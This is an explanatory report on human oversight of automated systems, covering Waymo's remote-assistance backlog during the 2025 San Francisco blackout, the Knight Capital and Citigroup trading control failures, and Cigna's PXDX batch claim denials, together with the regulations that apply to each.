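On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer, which made the remote employee a human-in-the-loop.

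Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Some lights had failed by noon, and Waymo reported no notable problems at them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

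Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to move the car after the rest, up to 64 stops. Waymo pointed out that the 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Some of these stops disrupted emergency services and public transit. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and that another Waymo car delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight,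 compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks it missed many others because its staff were busy with the emergency.

Some of these problems occurred before the surge or after the suspension. At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because stopping new trips doesn't clear cars already in the road.

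According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologized at a later city hearing and said that the surge in requests had delayed both remote assistance and answers on the hotline. The hotline was the backup for when a car got stuck, but it failed for the same reason as remote assistance. Dispatchers had already struggled to get help from the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response.

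On a quiet street, stopping and asking for help is a sensible safe state for one car that cannot proceed on its own, but at a busy junction it transfers the risk to anyone who needs to get past. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the disruption an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed (Fortune, 2025). According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the cars were blocking one another. A remote employee who handles each car separately may tell one to go while the car in front is still blocking it and waiting for an answer.

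Waymo made two changes that directly affect the backlog. An internal alert now goes off when requests about failed traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars.

The second change sends fewer decisions to a person. Its safety depends on how often remote staff used to stop a car from making a mistake, and Waymo gave no figure for this in its post or its filing. Fewer confirmations could increase the number of dangerous crossings, unless the new information about the power cut prevents the same mistakes.

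### How many remote operators a fleet needs

The average number of operators who are busy at any moment is

cars × time per request ÷ time between one car's requests

Suppose a company runs 800 cars, each car sends a help request once every two hours, and each request takes an operator 30 seconds to answer. These requests would keep about 3 operators busy on average (800 × 30 ÷ 7,200 seconds). If a power failure made each car send a request every three minutes, they would keep about 133 busy (800 × 30 ÷ 180 seconds).

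With ten operators and requests arriving at random, only about one request in 400 would have to wait on a normal day. During the power cut, the cars would make about 267 requests a minute, and ten operators can answer just 20. After three minutes every car would have asked once, and the operators would have answered 60 of them, leaving the other 740 standing at junctions. The situation wouldn't improve much after that, because each car that got an answer would drive for three minutes and then join the queue again. With 20 operators, about 120 cars would be moving at any moment and 680 would still be stuck.

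The real surge was much milder than this, since Waymo's cars averaged about two long stops each over 11 hours, but it had the same cause. Ten operators are enough on a normal day because the cars' problems are unrelated, so while one car is stuck at roadworks, most of the others are driving normally. A shared cause such as a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once, which can overwhelm the operators.

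Keeping 133 operators on duty for a rare power cut would be expensive. Applying one operator's answer to many cars, as Waymo's area marking does, would be cheaper. But a wrong answer would then apply to hundreds of cars, so it seems sensible to have a second person confirm it and to make it expire after about an hour.

The company also needs a rule for what to do if the queue still grows. For example, if the average wait passes one minute, the system could stop accepting rides and direct the cars to pull over. The rule should be automatic, because in the invented case nearly the whole fleet is stuck within three minutes, while Waymo took almost an hour to suspend rides after its requests surged. The cars must also be able to find a parking place without an operator's help. They would need this ability anyway if the mobile network failed and their requests could not reach the operators.

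A company can test all of this before the next power cut. It can replay the requests from a day like 20 December to its operators on a simulator, at the rate they originally arrived, and measure how long each car would have waited. It can repeat the exercise with twice as many cars before it expands the fleet. Dispatchers from the fire service could call the hotline during the exercise.

### What regulators check

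In much of the world, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Tests work well for a handover to a driver, because an examiner can sit in the car, ignore the transition demand and see whether the car stops. But a test of one car would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco. A Waymo car might cross a dark junction correctly every time on a test track, where its remote operator has no other cars to deal with.

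The UN's new regulation for fully automated driving places more weight on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests of this kind, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety management system is the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, and a safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that auditors must check the management system, vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and automated driving must be at least as safe as driving by a competent human.

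This approach can cover what track tests cannot, such as how a company staffs its remote assistance. But an auditor who read only Uber's policies in 2017 would not have learned that managers rarely watched the recordings. At a taxi company, the auditor should ask for the waiting times during the past year's busiest hour and the results of the last exercise.

Vehicle data can show whether handovers work in normal use. If a car records when it signalled the driver to take over, when the driver responded and what happened in the next 30 seconds, a regulator can see how often drivers fail to respond. The regulator can also see how often drivers respond quickly and then brake hard or swerve, which would suggest that they took control before they understood the situation on the road.

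Incident reports are useful only to people who can see them. California requires companies to report any stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that, at a CPUC conference in January 2026, Waymo treated its figures for the power cut as confidential and said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo published the total number of stops three weeks later, but San Francisco still could not see the length or location of each one, which it wants for emergency planning. Waymo reasonably objects that the total includes stops where the car may not have needed help. That is also a reason to release the details, because they would help to separate a two-minute wait in traffic from a 40-minute obstruction of an ambulance.

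Uber had faced much less scrutiny in Arizona. The NTSB found that the state had no safety-focused process for approving automated vehicle tests, and that federal guidance gave no way to evaluate the systems. It recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that the agency check whether each company had a plan for monitoring its safety drivers.

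### The rules in late 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the new rules in June 2026. The rules have two versions with the same content because the countries involved belong to two different agreements. The version under the 1958 agreement is numbered 185, and countries in that agreement must accept vehicles that another member has approved. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such requirement, according to an AFP report carried by CTV News.

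UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the secretary of the working party that prepared them told AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185 because Regulation 157 took seven months to enter into force, from June 2020 to January 2021, so the new regulation is probably not yet in force as of October 2026. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of a framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

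California divides the regulation of automated vehicles between the CPUC and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits the vehicles themselves. After the power cut, the DMV said it was developing rules on remote fleet operations, CBT News reported. In January 2026 Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking to address. San Francisco disagreed, and in February it asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size and joint exercises to test them. The DMV may have finished its rules since then, so a company planning a service in California needs to check the current text.

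The invented company, with 800 cars and ten remote operators, would comply with a seemingly strict rule requiring at least one operator for every 80 cars, yet 740 of its cars would still be stuck in the power cut. A better rule would set a maximum waiting time during a specified emergency, such as a power cut across a third of the city at rush hour, and require the company to show in an exercise that it can meet that limit.

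## Automated trading: order limits and kill switches

Faulty trading software can complete hundreds of thousands of trades within a few minutes, so trading firms rely mainly on limits that block an order before it reaches the market. They use kill switches to cancel orders that have not yet traded. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it had no limit that could stop its own software. Citigroup had several limits in 2022, but a trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click.

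### Knight Capital's faulty update

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight accepted the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying the findings.

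The old code, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on again, it would keep trading after the customer's order was filled.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for the programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off setting. From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

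Between about 8 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order.

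Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening. But their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the position also collected trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. One attempted fix was to undo the latest change, which is often a sensible way to repair software, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Only that code had kept those servers from running Power Peg, so they began sending faulty orders too.

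By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It paid a $12 million penalty on top of its trading loss and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Where Knight could have cut the loss

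The SEC identified several missing safeguards, any of which could have prevented the loss or reduced it.

| When | Missing safeguard | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A second technician checks every server | Found the missed server before 1 August |
| 8:01 a.m. | An alert that someone has to answer | Given staff almost an hour and a half to fix the fault |
| From 9:30 a.m. | A comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it | Stopped the extra orders once SMARS had filled the customer's |
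| First seconds or minutes | A position limit that blocks further orders | Stopped the trading automatically |
| First minutes | A rule on when to disconnect | Stopped the trading before anyone found the cause |

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and it lost about 7% of their value. If both rates had been constant, a $100 million limit would have blocked further orders after about 40 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million. At the same rates, if staff had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, the loss would have been about $50 million. The positions probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, so the loss from an early stop might have been even smaller.

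The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate, the positions would have passed the limit in under a second. Blocking all orders at $2 million might have often stopped trading needlessly, since the account also held trades from other sources. Knight could have set a warning at $2 million and an automatic stop at a higher figure.

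Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

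The trader did check the size, but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), 65 were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override. One of the soft blocks should have warned that the basket was worth more than $100 million, but it was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

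The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without reading the list. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out what happened to the whole basket.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
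| Hard blocks stopped them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Luck also helped limit the sales. The trading system rejected the seven orders because of missing data and a public holiday, not because of their size. The trader had also chosen a method that spread the sales over the whole day, so most of the orders had barely begun to trade when the trader cancelled them at 9:10, about 14 minutes after they started.

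By then Citi had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citi lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

Two teams could have alerted the trader. The first was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

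### Hard blocks and soft warnings

Citi set its hard block on the value of a single order at $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader meant to enter. The London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket, although Citi's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The FCA found that a basket block alone would have cancelled all 349 orders.

The soft blocks detected the mistake hundreds of times, but the trader overrode them all with one click. Traders were probably used to dismissing them. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the pop-up and sent orders with the wrong price limits, and said that traders often saw it because of data problems. The PRA also reports that Citi's internal auditors had warned in August 2020, 21 months before the $444 billion basket, that nobody monitored whether overrides of the soft blocks were appropriate.

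Changing a limit can remove a protection for much longer than dismissing a warning does. One of Citi's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. The increase may have been reasonable, since a 5% limit could have stopped many ordinary orders. But nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years, and on the day of the mistaken basket the control suspended only eight orders. Temporary changes should expire automatically unless someone renews them.

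On another Citi system, traders changed the maximum order size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit.

Firms can't replace every soft block with a hard one, because a hard limit must allow the largest legitimate trade. After the incident, Citi gave the London desk a basket limit of $4 billion. A trader who meant to sell $58 million but entered 50 times that amount would create a $2.9 billion basket, which is under the limit and about twice what Citi sold by mistake. The basket's average order would be worth about $8 million, far below the new $250 million limit for a single order. Unless another hard block caught the basket, the firm would depend on the trader heeding a soft warning.

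The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, gives non-binding guidance on both kinds of block in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones, and any change to its limit should involve the risk and compliance teams. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making the trader do something more deliberate than clicking, such as re-entering the order's details. It also wants the staff who monitor trading to receive an alert when an unusual number of soft blocks go off.

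Whether re-entry catches a mistake depends on what the trader has to re-enter. If Citi's trader had typed 58 million into the same box again, the mistake would have passed a second time. The trader would have had to explain the difference between $58 million and $444 billion if the system had required the basket's total value in dollars and compared that entry with its own figure.

### Why a kill switch does not undo trades

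An order is an offer to buy or sell, which a firm can withdraw until somebody accepts it. Once it trades, the firm has a contract with someone else. An exchange may cancel some trades at obviously wrong prices, but a firm can't count on that. Usually the firm has to reverse the position by trading again at whatever price it can get.

Suppose faulty software buys a million shares, pushing the price from $10 to $11 and paying $10.50 on average. The firm presses the kill switch, and the price falls back to $10. When the firm sells the shares, it pushes the price down and gets an average of $9.70. It has lost $800,000 even though the kill switch worked. Selling more slowly might get a better price, but the market could fall in the meantime.

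In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and a kill switch could not have compensated them for trades they had already made.

Cancelling open orders therefore completes only part of the failover. Somebody also has to take charge of the positions, decide how quickly to reduce them, and make sure the firm has enough capital to hold them in the meantime. The kill switch may cancel orders that were reducing the firm's risk, so that person needs to know which ones to send again. Similarly, a kill switch for a software agent can't restore a database the agent has already deleted.

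### What the US and EU rules require

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including when customers place their own trades through the broker's connection. According to the SEC, a broker must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

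Article 15 of RTS 6, the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, requires limits on price, order value, order volume, the number of messages a firm sends, and how many times a strategy can repeat without a person's involvement. ESMA interprets this as requiring hard blocks. Firms must also have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. If an outside company supplies the software, ESMA says the firm must be able to stop it without that company's consent.

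Article 9 requires a yearly self-assessment and a validation report. The firm's risk team has the main responsibility, its internal auditors, if it has any, review the assessment, and senior managers approve it. ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each article of the standard.

Article 10 requires firms to test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have revealed that Knight's monitoring screen fell behind in heavy trading, but it would not have exposed the fault in SMARS, which could send millions of orders without difficulty.

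The EU rules still apply when a trader approves every order, because ESMA says that trading is algorithmic if software sets an order's price, timing or size. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading systems as high-risk. ESMA's main concern about these systems is that many small adjustments could add up to a major, untested change in behaviour, so it wants firms to consider their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment.

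### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It concluded that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Some checked orders at an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

Testing and documentation were weaker. Some firms tested their algorithms in simple simulations that did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Others tested them without formal written procedures. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some had a weak understanding of how the supplier had developed the software. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the order limits, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the limits worked. Some yearly self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6.

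The FCA based these findings on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, on data it requested, and on meetings with some of the firms. It does not report sending test orders or asking a firm to use its kill switch. The description "adequate" is therefore better evidence of how the controls were designed than of whether they would have worked on a particular day.

The FCA's follow-up was limited, at least at first. Its response to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), states that the FCA had asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they would make the necessary improvements, and had made no further data requests since the review.

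A 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, where Citi had sold part of its basket, prompted EU authorities to carry out a wider review in 2024. ESMA reports that most firms had built limits into their trading and risk management, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

### What a yearly certificate proves

Knight's chief executive signed the firm's certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and the SEC treated this as a violation. A correctly worded certificate would not have reduced the loss, because the chief executive already thought he was certifying that the controls complied, and eight senior employees who had signed similar statements thought the same.

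Their confidence came from reviews that could not have revealed the problem. In its first assessment, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A review like this will not find a control that the firm needs but doesn't have.

A control can also stop working soon after a successful check. In November 2020 Citi's internal auditors concluded that key automated checks on orders in its electronic trading business were well designed and working. In January 2021 engineers switched off some duplicate checks, and a software bug also disabled the control that blocked repeated orders. Nobody found out until May, when the system sent more than a million orders for one client's trade, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed first. Citi's monitoring staff received no alert because the control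 that should have triggered one was off.

That control was out of action, undetected, for about four months. A monthly test would probably have revealed the fault within a few weeks, and a test after every software change could have revealed it the same day.

A yearly certificate gives one senior person a reason to ask for evidence, and it may help supervisors hold that person responsible. Citi's experience suggests that yearly reviews can also find weaknesses. In November 2020, its auditors rated only 61% of the controls they tested on the trader's desk as effective. The PRA acknowledged that Citi had fixed most of the problems its reviews found, but criticized it for acting too slowly. A certificate is weak evidence that controls work in practice unless the firm can also produce dated test results and show that it fixed the failures.

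Citi tested its trading systems one at a time, so it didn't know how a mistaken order would pass through all of them. It could have entered a fake $444 billion basket in a copy of the connected systems, with the outside price feed switched off. The test would pass only if the systems cancelled the entire basket, even after someone clicked "Override soft warnings".

A firm should time its kill switch as well. Citi's trader noticed something wrong at 9:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the basket, and succeeded at 9:10:30. At the morning's average rate, Citi sold about $350 million more in shares during those three and a half minutes.

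## Health insurance denials and the laws that require a human decision

A health insurer can take days or weeks to decide a claim, so it has far more time than a trading firm to have a person review doubtful cases. But a proper review can cost more than the treatment. Many laws require a person to decide anyway. The American insurer Cigna had doctors sign its denials, but under one system they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to its internal records.

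### How Cigna's doctors denied claims

The system is called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described it from internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. PXDX deals with bills for treatment the patient has already had:

1. The patient's doctor or laboratory sends Cigna a bill, with one code for the treatment and another for the diagnosis.
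2. Software compares the two codes with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial.
5. A medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, signs the denials in batches.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50. At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 would have taken 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

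According to the former employees, the medical directors saw no patient records. Each month the directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases. One director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022.

PXDX made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny small claims. Under the usual process, a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it. A denial could cost a few hundred dollars this way, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It had been paying for all of these tests without review, and estimated that the change would let it deny more than 17,800 a year and save about $2.4 million. The savings would be roughly $135 per denial, too little to cover the usual review.

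In the formula for review triggers, PXDX cut the cost of a review, c, almost to zero. But it probably also raised m, the share of errors that the reviewer misses, almost to 1, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can't see whether it contradicts the software.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

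Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose that 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and that patients with a good case were no more likely to appeal than anyone else. Appeals could then have corrected at most 1,500 of the 30,000 errors. In that case, an insurer that measured its mistakes by counting successful appeals would miss at least 95% of them.

### Cigna's reply

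In a public response, Cigna described PXDX as simple sorting software for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said it automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way, and that PXDX denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. According to Cigna, nobody went without care, because the review came after treatment. The patient's doctor could resubmit the bill with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to charge the patient for a denied claim. Cigna also said the savings went to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims.

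These points help gauge how much harm PXDX could do, but they don't show that the denials were correct. If the 94% figure held in those two months of 2022, the software checked about 5 million claims, and the dispute concerns the 300,000 it didn't pay automatically. Cigna said its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but did not say how long they take or how often they disagree with the software. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and repeatedly declined to give details.

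Cigna's best argument is that a mismatch may be only a coding error, which a clerk can correct as well as a doctor can. An insurer could handle such errors by asking the provider to check the code, without telling the patient that the treatment was unnecessary. Its doctors would then review only the claims where the provider stood by the diagnosis. If providers did so for one mismatch in five, reviewing those 60,000 claims for five minutes each would take about 16 full-time doctors instead of 78.

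### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna argued that it had complied with California law because PXDX allowed doctors to review claims and approve or deny them. The judge was not persuaded, reasoning that if the patients' allegations were true, the software was denying the claims, and a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it.

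Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director also had to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that the plans gave it discretion to use an algorithm, but the court disagreed because of that provision, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge*.

The ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law, because at that stage a judge has to assume that most of the allegations are true. The court also dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients could not challenge PXDX at all, because they had no evidence against a statement by Cigna's medical officer that the company sends a particular letter after every PXDX denial and that none of the three had received one.

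In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). If the judge approves the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, the two patients will ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of Cigna's customers. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It also faces a similar class action in Connecticut.

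### Why a signature was not a review

Cigna's PXDX software can approve a claim by itself, but it is designed to send every denial to a licensed doctor with the authority to refuse to sign. An auditor who saw only a flow chart of this process might conclude that Cigna had a human in the loop for every decision that could hurt a patient.

A doctor's signature is useful to the patient only if the doctor might have disagreed with the software. For that, the doctor needs information the software did not use and enough time to consider it. According to the former employees, Cigna's medical directors had neither. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if medical directors were only "rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would have difficulty meeting the state's requirement to be objective and flexible in each case.

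More time alone would not have fixed this, because a doctor who spent five minutes looking at the same two codes could only have confirmed that they didn't match. The codes did not show that the patient had bone pain.

### State laws on medical necessity

Even before PXDX, California law allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. The rule did not prevent PXDX, partly because it did not specify what the physician had to do before signing a denial.

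California's SB 1120, also called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, added rules about software in January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to review whether care is medically necessary, so Cigna could not avoid the law by showing that PXDX isn't an algorithm. Only a qualified clinician, not the software, can deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and the clinician must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Regulators can inspect the software, which must also take account of the individual patient rather than rely only on data about groups.

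A system like PXDX would probably have trouble meeting those conditions, because it compares codes and its reviewers reportedly saw no records. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and it does not require insurers to measure how often their clinicians catch the software's mistakes. An insurer could therefore give its doctors access to every file without knowing whether they read them.

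Other states have passed similar laws. Texas prohibits automated systems from making any part of a decision to deny care. In Maryland, software may not replace a health professional's role in these decisions. Arizona's law, in force since mid-2026, comes closest to prohibiting batch signatures. It requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

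State laws don't protect every patient, because federal law on employee benefits overrides many state rules about workplace health plans. State laws that regulate insurance are exempt, but the exemption generally doesn't cover plans in which the employer pays claims itself and hires an insurer only to process them. Two patients with Cigna cards could therefore have different rights. Federal law does require whoever runs a workplace plan to follow its terms, so terms about who decides claims can protect patients whom state law doesn't cover.

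### The insurance commissioners' pilot

In March 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, began a pilot of the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a standard set of questions about how insurers use AI. States used the questions in financial examinations, in examinations of how insurers treat customers, and in general inquiries, according to NAIC (2026). The NAIC later renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that regulators use it to gather evidence, and that it does not certify or rate insurers or create new law.

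Twelve states took part. According to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), by August they had been meeting almost weekly, and each could change the questions or add its own. The states planned to continue until the end of September, invite comments on a revised version, and adopt a final one at the NAIC's autumn meeting. The minutes give no findings about how insurers review claims.

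Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, also spoke at the August meeting. He said insurers should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. He added that a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the software. These were points for discussion, not requirements of the NAIC or of AM Best's ratings.

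When Imsirovic asks insurers how they govern AI, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. They mostly tell him this in conversation, and he has not seen much documentation. Even a documented example would prove little about a system like PXDX, because an insurer that denied 300,000 claims could probably find one decision that a doctor had changed. Regulators would learn more from the number of changes, the reasons for them, and the results of tests with known errors.

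Regulators also need to ask about any software that recommends or issues denials, whether or not the insurer calls it AI. Cigna says that PXDX does not involve AI or machine learning, so an insurer with a similar system might leave it out of its answers if asked only about AI.

### Automated decisions under EU and UK law

The American state laws require a clinician to make certain decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The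 rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which usually require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

This gives companies a reason to add a token reviewer. If a person takes part in the decision, the company may argue that it is no longer based *solely* on automated processing and that Article 22 does not apply. European data protection regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. By that standard, Article 22 would still apply if an employee signs whatever the software produces.

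The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for that person. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores, while the bank made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse.

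The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells insurers software for recommending denials, if the insurers nearly always follow the recommendations.

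A lender's frequent agreement with a score would not by itself prove that the lender relies strongly on it, just as a low override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. A regulator would also have to look at cases where the score was wrong.

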